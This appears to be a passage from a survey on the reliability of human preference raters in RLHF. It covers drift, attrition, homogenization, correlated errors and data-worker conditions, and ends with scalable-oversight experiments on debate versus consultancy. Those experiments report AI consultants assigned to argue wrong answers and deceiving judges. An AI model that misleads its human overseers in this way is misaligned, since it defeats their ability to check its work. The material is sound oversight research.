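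Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, used hidden repeats in a study of the phrase "rather than" in scientific papers. Two experienced researchers labelled 1,000 uses as annoying or legitimate, in two batches. In each batch, 40 early items reappeared later under new identifiers. One researcher gave the repeated items the same label 76% of the time and the other 84%.

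A rater can change labels without drifting overall. Suppose a rater labels 80 items a second time and changes 20 of the labels. If 10 go from legitimate to annoying and 10 go the other way, the rater is inconsistent but has not moved overall. If 18 go from legitimate to annoying and only 2 go back, the rater has become easier to annoy. Self-consistency is 75% in both cases, so reporting it alone would not distinguish them.

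Zamaraeva and colleagues saw signs of such a shift in one researcher, who also reported becoming more sensitive to the phrase. That researcher found 11.5% of the uses from 2026 papers annoying in the main set and 17.9% in a later set, while the other researcher's figure fell from 8.3% to 5.0%. Both judged the same later items, so a change in the material is unlikely to explain why their rates moved in opposite directions, although the counts are small.

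The study presented papers from 2019 and 2026 in random order, so a researcher who grew more irritable would have marked down papers from both years. The difference between the years is therefore more trustworthy than either rate. Developers comparing two models can get the same protection by having raters judge both in the same weeks, in mixed order. This method does not help them compare ratings of this year's model with ratings collected last year.

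### Falling agreement in a Setswana project

A small labelling project shows how hard it is to explain a decline in agreement without repeated items. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, mostly as positive, negative or neutral. They were native speakers who had trained together on 65 tweets. Agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. The steepest drop, from 0.82 to 0.64, came between the fourth and fifth batches.

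The time between the first and last student's label for the same tweet predicted agreement better than anything else the researchers examined.

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues blame scheduling. The fifth batch coincided with tests and deadlines, and the seventh with end-of-semester preparation. The students spread their work over more days, until the average gap in the last batch exceeded 20 days. The researchers suggest that people who label a tweet at about the same time have similar energy and read borderline cases similarly. They recommend having everyone label each batch within a set window.

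Fatigue could also explain the decline, and the researchers think reduced engagement contributed to it. In later batches, two of the students more often gave the same label several times in a row, which may mean they were no longer thinking about each tweet. But longer runs can also come from a change in standard. If someone labels 43% of tweets neutral, 42% negative and 15% positive in random order, the average run is 1.6 labels long. If the shares become 60%, 30% and 10%, the average run rises to about 1.9, even if the person considers every tweet carefully. The students' averages rose from 1.4–1.5 to 1.7–1.9.

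Haste is a less likely explanation. The students sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement was stable, and they spent about as long on tweets they disagreed about as on the rest.

Scheduling may not explain the difference in agreement, because the early batches had both short gaps and high agreement. The first two batches contained 1,000 tweets and had average gaps of less than a day, so they could account for most of the 901 tweets in the top row. Any other change for the worse over the project, such as less care, lower morale or harder tweets, would then produce the same table. Tweet length and how clearly the tweets were in Setswana made almost no difference to agreement, but neither measures irony, which the researchers name as a source of difficulty. Comparing agreement at short and long gaps within the same batch would test the scheduling explanation better.

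The top row also suggests that the students may have shared answers. Mood and energy change over hours, so if the scheduling explanation were right, agreement should be almost as high for a gap of ten minutes as for one of 30 seconds. But agreement drops from 0.98 to 0.80 after the first minute and is no lower for gaps of up to a day. It is hard for three people working separately to stay within a minute of one another. At 15 seconds a tweet, two people whose speeds differ by 5% are a minute apart after 80 tweets. The labelling software did not show the students one another's labels, and there is no direct evidence that they conferred. But sitting together and talking would explain both the timing and the near-perfect agreement on tweets that the researchers call ambiguous.

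Whether the recommendation is worth copying depends on the cause. A fixed window might improve the students' judgments if they were drifting apart because they were tired, but if they were sharing answers, it would raise agreement because the three of them would in effect be giving one opinion. An organiser could find out which by randomly assigning some batches to a single day and others to several weeks, keeping the raters apart, and repeating some items without telling them. The repeated items would also show whether each person's standard had moved, which agreement figures can't show.

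### Inconsistent preferences

Most preference datasets contain no planned repeats, so researchers have to look for accidental ones. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) did this for two public datasets in their paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They used software that measures similarity in meaning to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if the two ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale.

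In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, 19.9% of 683 such pairs were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, 35.7% of 673 were. One PRISM participant rated the same exchange, "Hello" and a friendly greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many ratings do not record a preference, because people answer when asked even if they have no opinion. The greeting is a persuasive example. In other cases, they argue, people form an opinion on the spot from whatever they happen to notice. For most pairs, however, the method shows only that two ratings differ, and the prompts may differ too. PluriHarms contained no exact repeats, so the researchers accepted a looser match there, and all 673 PluriHarms comparisons came from seven pairs of prompts. In four of those pairs, one prompt was meant to be more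 harmful than the other, so a 15-point gap between their ratings could be correct.

The three pairs that the researchers judged equivalent are better evidence. On these, 16.7% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points. This is still inconsistency but not necessarily drift, because the ratings may not have moved in one direction over time. The method also cannot detect people who consistently misunderstand the question, such as by always taking "helpful" to mean "informative", because their repeated ratings would still agree.

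Removing the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average, so the inconsistency did not cancel out.

That figure shows how much the choice of raters matters, but not whether the new verdicts are better. Removing the same number of raters at random would also flip some close votes, and only the flips beyond that number would be due to inconsistency. The scale may also link strictness with consistency. If someone rates every prompt between 90 and 100, their ratings can never differ by 15 points, while the ratings of someone who uses the whole scale easily can. Filtering would then favour people who call everything harmful, and it could make the panel less varied. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve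 a reward model.

Their results do give organisers a reason to plan repeats from the start, because they can't screen out inconsistent raters at recruitment. Age, politics, personality and other traits hardly predicted who would be inconsistent, and inconsistency persisted among people who had passed attention checks.

### Rater state as a possible cause

When raters drift together, they must share a cause, which could be the work itself. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that long exposure to distressing material may change what raters reward. They suspect that raters under strain start to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support over answers that soon turn to practical advice. In the comparison formula, x would measure this kind of support and w would grow with exposure.

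They use a simple calculation to show how such a shift could reach the finished model. Suppose 20% of comparisons come from raters under strain, who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose the supportive answer. The overall share choosing it rises by 3 points. If it rises from 50% to 53%, the reward model would score the supportive answer about 0.12 higher. Training can amplify this gap. If the penalty for straying from the starting model has a strength of 0.1, a gap of 0.12 multiplies the odds of the supportive answer by exp(0.12/0.1), or about 3.3.

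Raters who share working conditions would also provide less information than the same number of independent raters. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and the correlation within each group is 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. These inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured the correlation among preference raters or shown that the proposed shift happens.

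Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer five predictions. The most direct is that a rater's preference for unconditional support grows as the rater sees more distressing content. Only someone with a company's internal records could test this. The other four concern the finished models. The supportive style should be strongest on prompts about trauma or loneliness, and models whose raters worked under different conditions should differ most on such prompts. Affected models should also offer more reassurance relative to advice and give a stock refusal less often when a user hints at suicide.

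Those four predictions are weak tests of the hypothesis, because a company might train its model to be warm on purpose. The paper acknowledges this, and also that most evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderators, not from people who compare chatbot answers. According to the paper, the hypothesis would lose support if preferences stayed stable over time after accounting for the topic, the model version and changes in the instructions. The organiser of a standing panel could run a better test than any outsider by randomly assigning raters to more or less distressing work, with their consent and proper support, and then giving everyone the same anchor pairs.

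### Adjusting to changing reliability

Software can adjust to changes in a rater's reliability if an organiser can measure them. Mou and colleagues work on learning to defer, in which an AI system chooses whether to answer each item or pass it to a human expert. Most such systems treat the expert's accuracy as fixed. Their system learns how accuracy changes over a session and considers whether the expert's recent answers were correct. It passes more items to the expert when they are doing well and fewer when they are tiring.

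In an image-labelling test, the researchers simulated three experts whose accuracy followed the records of real annotators. Their system was more accurate than one that ignored time, scoring 93.7% against 90.4%, 93.7% against 91.5% and 94.8% against 93.9%. Replaying 200 actual answers from each annotator gave similar gains, although the smallest was not distinguishable from zero. The method also did better with a simulated radiologist, but the researchers had deliberately exaggerated the radiologist's decline over the working week.

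Most of the improvement in the image test came from knowing the expert's usual pattern in advance. When the researchers withheld all feedback on whether the expert had been right, accuracy fell by at most 0.36 points. Feedback mattered more when the expert had an unexpected bad spell, but it still added at most 0.58 points for any annotator. A rater whose standard changes slowly over a year has no daily pattern to learn, so these results may have little bearing on long-term drift.

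The researchers also found nine annotators in the image dataset who had passed the official attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of a session. These cases were hand-picked, so they don't show how common such declines are, only that passing a check does not guarantee good work an hour later.

The method works only if someone can later establish whether the expert was right. For preferences that nobody can check, an organiser could instead use each rater's recent answers to anchor pairs as the input, and give less weight to raters whose answers have changed. This would work when individual raters drift. If the whole panel had drifted together, reducing everyone's weight equally would change nothing, and the organiser would have to correct the ratings for the shift or collect them again.

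## How a panel narrows: who leaves and how those who stay grow alike

Homogenization is a loss of variety in a panel's judgments. It can happen because some kinds of people never join or soon leave, or because the members who stay start to judge alike. An organiser needs to know which, because new recruits can restore a missing group but will not help for long if they all pick up the same habits from the panel.

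### Who joins and who stays

Survey panels lose most of the people they approach before the first questionnaire. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026) gives the losses at each stage for a survey in August 2026. About 12% of the people Pew approached answered a recruitment survey, and 74% of those it then invited agreed to join. Of everyone who had agreed since 2014, 40% were still active, and 92% of the active members in the sample completed the survey. So of every 1,000 people Pew approached, about 120 answered, 89 joined, 36 were still active and 33 took part. An organiser who reported only the 92% would make participation look much higher than it was.

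The Dutch LISS panel, which began with a random sample of households in 2007, did much better at recruitment. According to its *Methodology*, 48% of the households joined, partly because the organisers visited people at home and lent equipment to those without internet access. The panel loses about 12% of its respondents a year, which would leave 60% after four years.

These departures follow several patterns. Lugtig, Das and Scherpenzeel (2014), in *Nonresponse and attrition in a probability-based online panel for the general population*, grouped LISS members by their response records over the first 48 months. Of the 8,148 original members, 30% answered almost every month. Another 19% dropped out within about a year, and 21% left later, in two waves. The rest answered irregularly, faded slowly or never really started. One demanding questionnaire about income and assets seems to have led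 people who were already losing interest to leave sooner.

The most loyal members had a median age of 52, compared with 44 in the country's population. Among them, 42% were in couples without children, compared with 27% of the population, and only 11% lived in the most urban areas, compared with 19%.

Leaving made some imbalances worse and corrected others. People in the most urban areas were less likely to join and more likely to leave. People over 65 were reluctant to join, making up 10% of the original members but 15% of the population. Those who joined tended to stay, and made up 16% of the most loyal group. An organiser therefore can't assume that those who leave resemble those who refused to join. Voting was more reassuring, since the original members' reported votes in the 2006 election were within two percentage points of the actual result for every party, as were those of the members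 active in 2011.

Panels that last for decades lose far more people, although they visit them less often.

| Panel | Period | Who remained |
|---|---|---|
| LISS, original members | First four years | About 58% still answered at least some of the time |
| Pew's American Trends Panel | 2014 to 2026, with new recruits most years | 40% of everyone who had agreed to join |
| Panel Study of Income Dynamics (US) | 1968 to 1989 | About half |
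| Panel Study of Income Dynamics (US) | 1968 to 2005 | Under a third |

The last figure comes from Lemay's *Understanding the Mechanism of Panel Attrition* (2009) and includes many members who had died. Lemay also found that people in less settled circumstances, such as those who did not own their home or were just entering adulthood, were more likely to leave. The UK's Understanding Society panel has a similar record, with Cabrera-Álvarez reporting a response rate of 32.8% in its main sample after 15 waves.

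Heavy losses need not ruin a panel. *An Analysis of Sample Attrition in Panel Data* (Fitzgerald, Gottschalk and Moffitt, 1998) examined the US income panel after it had lost half its members. Poorer people and those with unstable earnings had left more often, but the paper found no strong evidence that this had seriously distorted the panel. The number of people who leave is therefore a poor guide to the damage, which depends on whether their leaving is related to the answers the organiser is trying to collect.

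In political surveys, interest in the subject matters more to who stays than the strength of people's views. *The Politics of Survey Participation* (Thornton and Dejesus Lina, 2026) compared 22,112 respondents by whether they returned for a second interview after US elections from 1980 to 2016. On a scale from 1 to 3, interest in the campaign averaged 2.20 among those who returned and 2.06 among those who dropped out. Of those who returned, 23% had planned not to vote, compared with 30% of those who dropped out.

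After allowing for other characteristics, Thornton and Dejesus Lina found no link between whether people returned and either how loyal they were to their party or how differently they felt about the two parties. People with extreme positions on issues were slightly less likely to return. The result for interest also held in two panels that re-interviewed people after four years, but the result for non-voters did not. In the 2016–2020 panel, people who had planned to abstain were more likely to return than supporters of the winning candidate.

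If raters behave similarly, a standing panel would gradually fill up with people who find AI interesting, though not necessarily with zealots. They might write better critiques than people who are bored by AI, and be more patient with a long technical answer than most users. The study doesn't cover who agreed to the first interview, as Thornton and Dejesus Lina acknowledge, and Pew's figures suggest that most of the selection happens at that stage.

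A verified panel also loses applicants at the identity check, and nobody has published figures comparing their judgments of AI outputs with those of the people who pass.

### What weighting and refreshment can repair

Survey organisers correct known imbalances with weights. If women make up 40% of a panel and 50% of the population, each woman's answer counts as 1.25 answers and each man's as 0.83. Pew weights its panel on age, education, race, religion, volunteering, internet use and party, among other things.

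Weighting works if people who left would have answered like the remaining members with the same recorded traits. It fails when an unrecorded trait affects both participation and answers. *Countering Non-Ignorable Nonresponse in Survey Models with Randomized Response Instruments* (2024) gives the example of social trust. If trusting people are more likely to answer surveys and also more likely to disapprove of Donald Trump, the sample will still overstate disapproval of him after ordinary weighting.

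A rater panel could have the same problem. Suppose half of the public is keen on AI and half is wary of it, at every age and level of education. If 80% of keen people and 50% of wary people approve of a certain chatbot answer, public approval is 65%. If 60% of keen members stay on the panel but only 30% of wary ones do, two-thirds of the remaining members will be keen, and the panel's approval rate will be 70%. Weighting on age or education cannot remove this five-point error, because keen members are equally overrepresented in every age group and at every level of education.

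Pew Research Center's *Why and how we’re weighting surveys for past presidential vote* explains that Pew's polls underestimated support for Trump in 2024 even though Pew already weighted on party. In June 2025 it began also weighting on past vote, which moved 182 of 184 estimates from two surveys by one point or less. Pew also found that Democrats with a college degree were more likely to remain active in the panel, so it "retires" them at a higher rate than other members.

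Some evidence suggests that once people have joined a panel, hidden differences between them have little effect on who keeps responding. SSRS, a US polling company, recorded its panel members' preferences in the 2024 presidential race early in the year and then tracked who answered its surveys. Trump and Harris supporters were about equally likely to respond, whether or not the analysis took party into account. SSRS notes that the analysis covers only people who had already agreed to join a panel, and the company has an interest in its own panel looking good. But the result fits the Dutch voting figures, and together they suggest that recruitment deserves more attention than attrition.

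Pollsters could discover their error by comparing their polls with election results. There is no equivalent check on how many users prefer a blunt answer to a gentle one, so a rater panel could be wrong about this by five percentage points for years without anyone noticing.

A refreshment sample can help show how attrition has changed a panel, as in the Dutch pension example. *Handling Attrition in Longitudinal Studies* (2013) notes that researchers rarely use them this way and usually ignore attrition. LISS had drawn seven refreshment samples by 2023, several of which deliberately included more people from groups that had been reluctant to join.

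But newcomers can only replace the kinds of people who would agree to join. In the example above, recruiting new members at random would correct the approval rate if wary people joined as readily as keen ones. If wary people were also half as likely to join, the refreshment sample would itself be two-thirds keen. It would match the old panel, and the organiser might take that as proof that nothing was wrong.

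Weighting also makes the panel's average less precise when a group is nearly absent. Suppose 20% of a chatbot's users are working in their second language, but only five of a panel's 100 raters are. Each of the five must count four times, which makes the panel's average as uncertain as one from 68 equally weighted raters. The bigger risk is that five people represent a fifth of the users, so one rater's unusual taste in punctuation gets 4% of the total weight.

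The people who stay change too, which makes old weights inaccurate. In another study of its panel, SSRS found that within 12 months 42% of members changed their answer about how often they talked to their neighbours. When members reported a change in their education, their political ideology had also changed in 40% of cases. SSRS asks members to update their profiles every year. An organiser who checked a rater's identity and background only in 2024 would still know who the person was in 2026 but might be wrong about whom they represented.

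### Turnover and conditions in AI data work

Members of the LISS survey panel spend about half an hour a month on questionnaires, for which they earn €15 an hour. In a survey of 160 US data workers, Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* found a median of 29 paid hours a week. A data worker at that median works more hours in a week than a LISS member does in four years, so the terms of employment probably matter much more to whether data workers stay.

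Those terms are often poor. The median wage in the survey was $15 an hour. About two-thirds of workers spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, 26% waited for more than eight hours, and only 30% were paid for such time. At the median wage, someone with 29 paid hours and eight unpaid ones earns about $11.80 an hour overall. The survey came from a union that wants to organise these workers, and discontented workers may be overrepresented in it, but journalists describe much the same conditions.

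The most detailed account is Josh Dzieza's feature *You Could Be Next*, from The Verge and New York Magazine. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (科技迷M, 2026) retells it in Chinese. Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers, many of them at Mercor. One woman, Katya, joined a project that stopped two days later, and a supervisor then announced that it was over. On a later project, managers gave half an hour's notice of new tasks, and workers rushed to finish as many as they could before the tasks ran out. Her next project was similar but paid $8 an hour less and required more work in the same time.

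Almost everyone Dzieza interviewed described projects on which demands grew while time limits and pay shrank. Managers replaced people who could not keep up with new recruits. One worker, Chris, switched off the software that timed him and worked unpaid so that he would seem faster. A cut in the time limit from eight hours per task to three and a half led a retail expert to start asking chatbots for help, a kind of fraud that identity checks cannot catch.

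Whole projects can end just as suddenly. In November 2025, Mercor told thousands of contractors that a project for Meta was over, then offered them similar work at lower pay, Business Insider reported. Companies can close too. Sama, a data company that used to work for Meta and OpenAI, was liquidating its assets in November 2026, according to Perrigo's *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (2026).

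No data company seems to publish how many of its raters stay for a year. If a developer buys ratings in six-week contracts and 80% of the raters return for each new contract, only 17% of the original team will remain for the ninth, about a year later. The vendor's pool could still look stable. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays about 30,000 contractors a day, but that figure would be the same if all of them were replaced every year.

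Some people stay for a long time without any security. Krista Pawloski, who started working on MTurk in 2008, described her experience in an October 2026 article from In These Times called *What the End of Amazon's MTurk Tells Us About Today's AI Race*. But a panel needs the same people to be available for the same kind of task in March and in September, and neither the rater nor the manager can promise that under the terms Dzieza describes. A panel probably cannot last unless someone pays raters to stay available, for example by guaranteeing a minimum number of hours.

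Insecurity also affects who stays. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, people with a second job and new graduates among those who do this work. Those who find steady jobs will tend to leave, as will people who can't start work at half an hour's notice, such as many parents of small children. The panel would keep people with few other job options and flexible evenings, and the usual weighting variables record neither trait.

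### Why shared errors matter

Even a panel that remained a perfect cross-section of the public could lose variety if its members came to make the same mistakes. Averaging ratings improves accuracy because raters' errors tend to cancel out, and it helps less as those errors become more alike.

Suppose n raters score the same answer, each with an error of variance σ², and the errors of any two raters have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average score is then

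σ²/n × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the raters were independent, ρ would be 0 and the variance would be σ²/n. Setting the formula above equal to σ² divided by some smaller number of independent raters, and solving for that number, gives the effective number of raters:

n(effective) = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Raters | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 29 | 14 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 17 | 4.8 |
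| 1,000 | 91 | 20 | 5.0 |

A correlation of 0.05 between raters' errors would be almost impossible to notice when comparing two raters, yet it makes 100 raters equivalent to about 17 independent ones. Hiring another 900 adds only about three more, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation (here the limit is 20). A panel with correlated errors therefore gains more from a few people who make different mistakes than from many who make the usual ones.

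The formula covers errors that raise scores on some items and lower them on others. A bias that every rater has on every item, such as adding 0.3 points out of politeness, is worse because it does not shrink as the panel grows. The expected squared error of the average is the square of the bias plus the variance, so a shared bias of 0.3 always contributes 0.09. If σ is 1, twelve independent raters without the bias would have an expected squared error of 1/12, or about 0.083, and would do better than a million raters with it.

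Measuring ρ requires items with known answers, since otherwise nobody can tell whether raters who agree are right or have made the same mistake. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of ρ for a team of preference raters, or shown whether it rises with tenure.

### How raters come to judge alike

Shared guidelines have the best-documented effect. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2022), Röttger and colleagues had three groups of 20 people label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. On a 0-to-1 scale of agreement like the Setswana project's, the group with no guidelines scored about 0.2, the group with a short definition did no better, and the group with detailed guidelines scored almost 0.8. The detailed guidelines produced this similarity without anyone serving on a panel for years. The experiment does not show whether they made the labels better,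 because that depends on whether the developer wants people's own views or a consistent application of a rule.

Calibration meetings, where raters compare their judgments of sample items and settle differences, should also make raters more alike, but the evidence is weak. Agreement barely changed among Markiewicz and colleagues' annotators, who had such a session, and it fell among the Setswana students, who trained together. OpenAI's screened raters agreed with one another less often than newcomers did. None of these studies was designed to test meetings, and each result has other possible explanations. But the results count against the idea that raters under the same management inevitably become alike.

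Raters also talk to each other outside formal meetings. Mercor's workers share Slack channels with hundreds of members, although their contracts forbid them from naming the client, even to colleagues. *I Work in Hollywood*, a first-person account by a television writer, describes daily video calls where people grading chatbot answers from 1 to 5 could discuss difficult tasks with their managers.

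Experiments on group estimates show how such talk could help or harm. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students factual questions, such as the population density of Switzerland. Each student answered each question five times, and some could see other people's estimates between answers. The answers of those who could moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group as a whole did not become more accurate.

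Discussion worked much better at an event in Buenos Aires, which Navajas and colleagues described in 2018 in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*. More than 5,000 people answered general-knowledge questions alone, then discussed some of them in groups of five and agreed on an answer. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual ones. Unlike the Zurich students, who saw only numbers, people in Buenos Aires could explain their reasons. The groups also could not influence one another, so their remaining errors could still cancel out. In a Slack channel with hundreds of raters, people can share their reasons too, but they can all influence one another.

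Both experiments used questions with correct answers. Neither shows what happens when people discuss for a year which condolence letter sounds more sincere.

Removing dissenters can narrow a panel quickly. Suppose 70 of 100 raters prefer brief answers and 30 prefer detailed ones, as a matter of taste. Every three months, the organiser dismisses the ten raters who agree least with the others and recruits ten replacements from a population with the same 70–30 split. The minority falls from 30 to 23, then 16, 9 and 3. Within a year, the chance that two raters agree rises from 58% to 94%, although nobody has changed their mind and no rating has become more accurate.

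This assumes that the organiser measures agreement perfectly and scores raters only on matters of taste. Real quality controls also catch careless people, and no experiment seems to have separated this effect from the removal of dissenters in a working panel. Ghafouri and colleagues came closest, finding that removing inconsistent raters changed many majority verdicts, but a rater can be inconsistent without being a dissenter. Pew, by contrast, removed three of 5,169 completed interviews in August 2026 for signs of carelessness, such as leaving many questions blank, and none for unusual opinions.

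Using the same AI tools may be the strongest cause of convergence among raters. Data companies forbid it, and Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) describes agencies with more than 10,000 contractors auditing their staff for it. Suppose that 20 of 100 raters paste in answers from the same chatbot and the other 80 work independently. The 20 make identical errors, so the variance of the panel's average is (80 + 20²)/100² = 0.048 times that of a single rater. The average is therefore about as precise as that of 21 independent raters. If the organiser knew who the 20 were and counted them as one person, it would be as precise as that of 81.

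This can happen without raters cheating, because many employers now offer AI suggestions as part of the task. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara randomly gave some of 410 annotators a language model's suggested labels for subjective tasks. The suggestions made annotators more confident but no faster, and annotators adopted them often enough to change the overall distribution of labels. Language models also scored higher when graded against the assisted labels. This is strong evidence of an immediate effect, and a worrying one for scalable oversight, since a human check on an AI grader provides little assurance if the human has just read the AI's answer. It remains unclear whether long-serving raters learn to resist poor suggestions or come to rely on them more.

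### What rising agreement can mean

If agreement rises over a year, the raters may have come to understand the task better or the panel may have lost variety, and both can produce the same figure. Suppose raters start out judging 70% of yes-or-no items correctly and make independent mistakes, so that any two of them agree 58% of the time. In one panel, practice raises accuracy to 85%, and agreement rises to 74.5%. In another, accuracy stays at 70%, but raters increasingly make mistakes on the same items until agreement also reaches 74.5%. This requires a correlation of about 0.39 between their errors, which makes 100 raters the equivalent of about 2.5 independent ones.

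Items with known answers easily distinguish the two panels, since one is right 85% of the time and the other 70%. They also show whether raters tend to make mistakes on the same items. If 60 of 100 raters miss one item while almost everyone gets the next one right, collecting more votes will not correct the panel's answer to the first item.

Where no answer key exists, an organiser can give the same items to outside raters who have never met the panel. If the panel has come to understand the written guidelines better, careful outsiders with the same guidelines and plenty of time should tend to reach the same verdicts. If members have instead developed a private convention, such as marking down any answer that begins with a compliment, the outsiders will not know about it. The comparison can't detect a bias that the outsiders share, such as a general fondness for long answers. Outsiders may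 also disagree with the panel because they are inexperienced, so the organiser has to look at their reasons as well as their votes.

For some tasks, the developer wants uniform ratings. If a rule forbids a chatbot from revealing a private person's address, a rater who thinks the rule is too strict should still apply it, and differences between raters are mostly noise. Röttger and colleagues recommend detailed guidelines when a developer wants one standard applied consistently, and few guidelines when it wants to learn the range of people's views. They argue that problems arise when a project does not choose between the two.

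A panel can lose some variety without getting worse. Raters should agree on a rule such as which addresses count as private, and if they never made mistakes in applying it, one rater would be enough. But raters who agree on a rule can still make the same errors. If a calibration meeting settles on a misreading, such as treating a shop's address as private, everyone will repeat it. Much of what developers ask raters to judge also combines questions that need a common standard with questions that don't. Whether a medical answer is accurate calls for a common standard, but whether it sounds condescending may depend on who is reading, and a single "which is better?" question records both judgments in one click.

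### How models pick up raters' habits

A few people's habits matter more when those people supply most of the ratings. Suppose ten members of a 100-person panel supply 60% of the ratings and the other 90 share the rest equally. Even if everyone's errors are independent, individual quirks affect the panel's average about as much as they would in a panel of 26 people who each supplied the same number of ratings.

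Models can learn such quirks. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) studied language-understanding datasets in which a few crowd workers had written most of the examples. Models performed better when the input identified the worker who wrote each example, and they could often recognise the most productive workers from the text alone. They frequently did worse on examples from workers who had not contributed to the training data, so some of their apparent skill at the task was familiarity with particular workers.

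That study examined text that workers had written, which shows far more of a person's style than a choice between two answers, so preference ratings may reflect individual style less. The InstructGPT reward models predicted the choices of raters outside their training data almost as well as those of raters in it, although that test could not detect habits that the whole team shared.

In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), Juzek and Ward looked for such a shared habit in a finished model. They investigated why chatbots use words such as "delve" and "intricate" so often, and identified words that Meta's Llama model seemed to favour because of training on human feedback. To imitate the rating process, they then asked people to choose between versions of a text with and without such words. Participants systematically preferred the versions with them. A reward model would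 learn even a slight preference like this if it were repeated over thousands of comparisons.

Juzek and Ward suggest that raters may have different expectations of language than users do. Their experiment makes it plausible that raters passed on a taste for certain words to the models, but it cannot show that only raters have this taste, because companies do not release raters' choices along with their identities. If most users also like "delve" at first and tire of it only after seeing it many times, the cause would be the use of one-off comparisons, which miss the effect of repetition, rather than the choice of raters.

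The most recent evidence is weaker. In Markiewicz and colleagues' study, a small Llama model did marginally better when trained on the annotators' later labels. This could be because the annotators developed shared habits that the model learned, or because they got better at the task. To tell the difference, a developer could train one reward model on a standing panel's ratings and another on the same number of ratings from newcomers, then test both on the choices of people in neither group. No developer appears to have published such a comparison.

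## Judging work that raters cannot check unaided

A panel's ratings could be wrong even if the panel kept out fraud, held its standards steady and stayed varied. Suppose a verified rater carefully reads a long proof, misses a subtle gap in it and approves the proof, then does the same six months later. Both ratings are authentic and consistent but wrong, and nothing in the rater's account history would reveal the error.

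Such errors matter more as models outperform the people who rate them, as one of Anthropic's models narrowly did in Shi and colleagues' study. Leike described an experiment that imitates this situation by having a small model label the training data for a much larger one. The larger model ended up better than the small one on ordinary language tasks, but hardly better at predicting which answers people prefer. Leike took this as some evidence that human feedback will not keep up with more capable models, while noting that people differ from small models.

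### How debate and consultancy work

In a debate, two AI systems defend opposite answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do picks one. Each debater has a reason to point out the other's errors. The method depends on the assumption that lying is harder than exposing a lie.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer the researchers assign it. The assigned answer is correct half the time, and the judge can question the consultant but hears from no opponent. Consultancy is a deliberately pessimistic model of ordinary human feedback, where a rater can rely only on the system's own account.

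Researchers must know the right answer to score the judges, so they create the gap in knowledge artificially. In the best-known experiments, the judge answers a question with two possible answers about a science-fiction story of several thousand words that only the debaters can read. Debaters can quote short passages, which software marks as genuine, but they can choose misleading ones.

### Experiments with human judges

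In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used people in every role because the AI systems of the time argued badly. Their 19 participants, most from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges between February and August 2023. After each session, everyone learned the right answer.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo instead of human debaters. The model wrote 16 versions of each argument, and software picked the most persuasive. They recruited 30 judges and kept the 21 who agreed most with the others and explained their verdicts best. These judges got no feedback after initial training.

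In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose a subject on which judges already had opinions, COVID-19. Half of the 68 judges held mainstream views on it and half held sceptical ones. They decided whether factual claims about the disease were true. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant.

| Study | Human judges | How long they served | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy with consultancy |
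|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | 19 | Up to seven months | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues, AI debaters | From the same 19 | July and August | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | 21 | Up to eleven weeks | 88% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 68 | Seven to nine short sessions per method | 70% | 60% |

Debate did better than consultancy in every row except the one with early AI debaters. In 2023, GPT-4 was poor at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when an AI consultant argued for the wrong answer and only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judges in 40% of sessions. These results are dated, since current systems argue far better than GPT-4 did, but they suggest that a better adviser makes a lone judge's work harder unless someone argues the other side.

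The judges' mistakes support that reading. Khan and colleagues examined all 161 wrong verdicts in their main test. In 74% of the consultancy errors, the judge failed to get the key evidence out of a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. In 67% of the debate errors, the debater with the right answer chose poor quotations, a fault that a more capable debater should correct.

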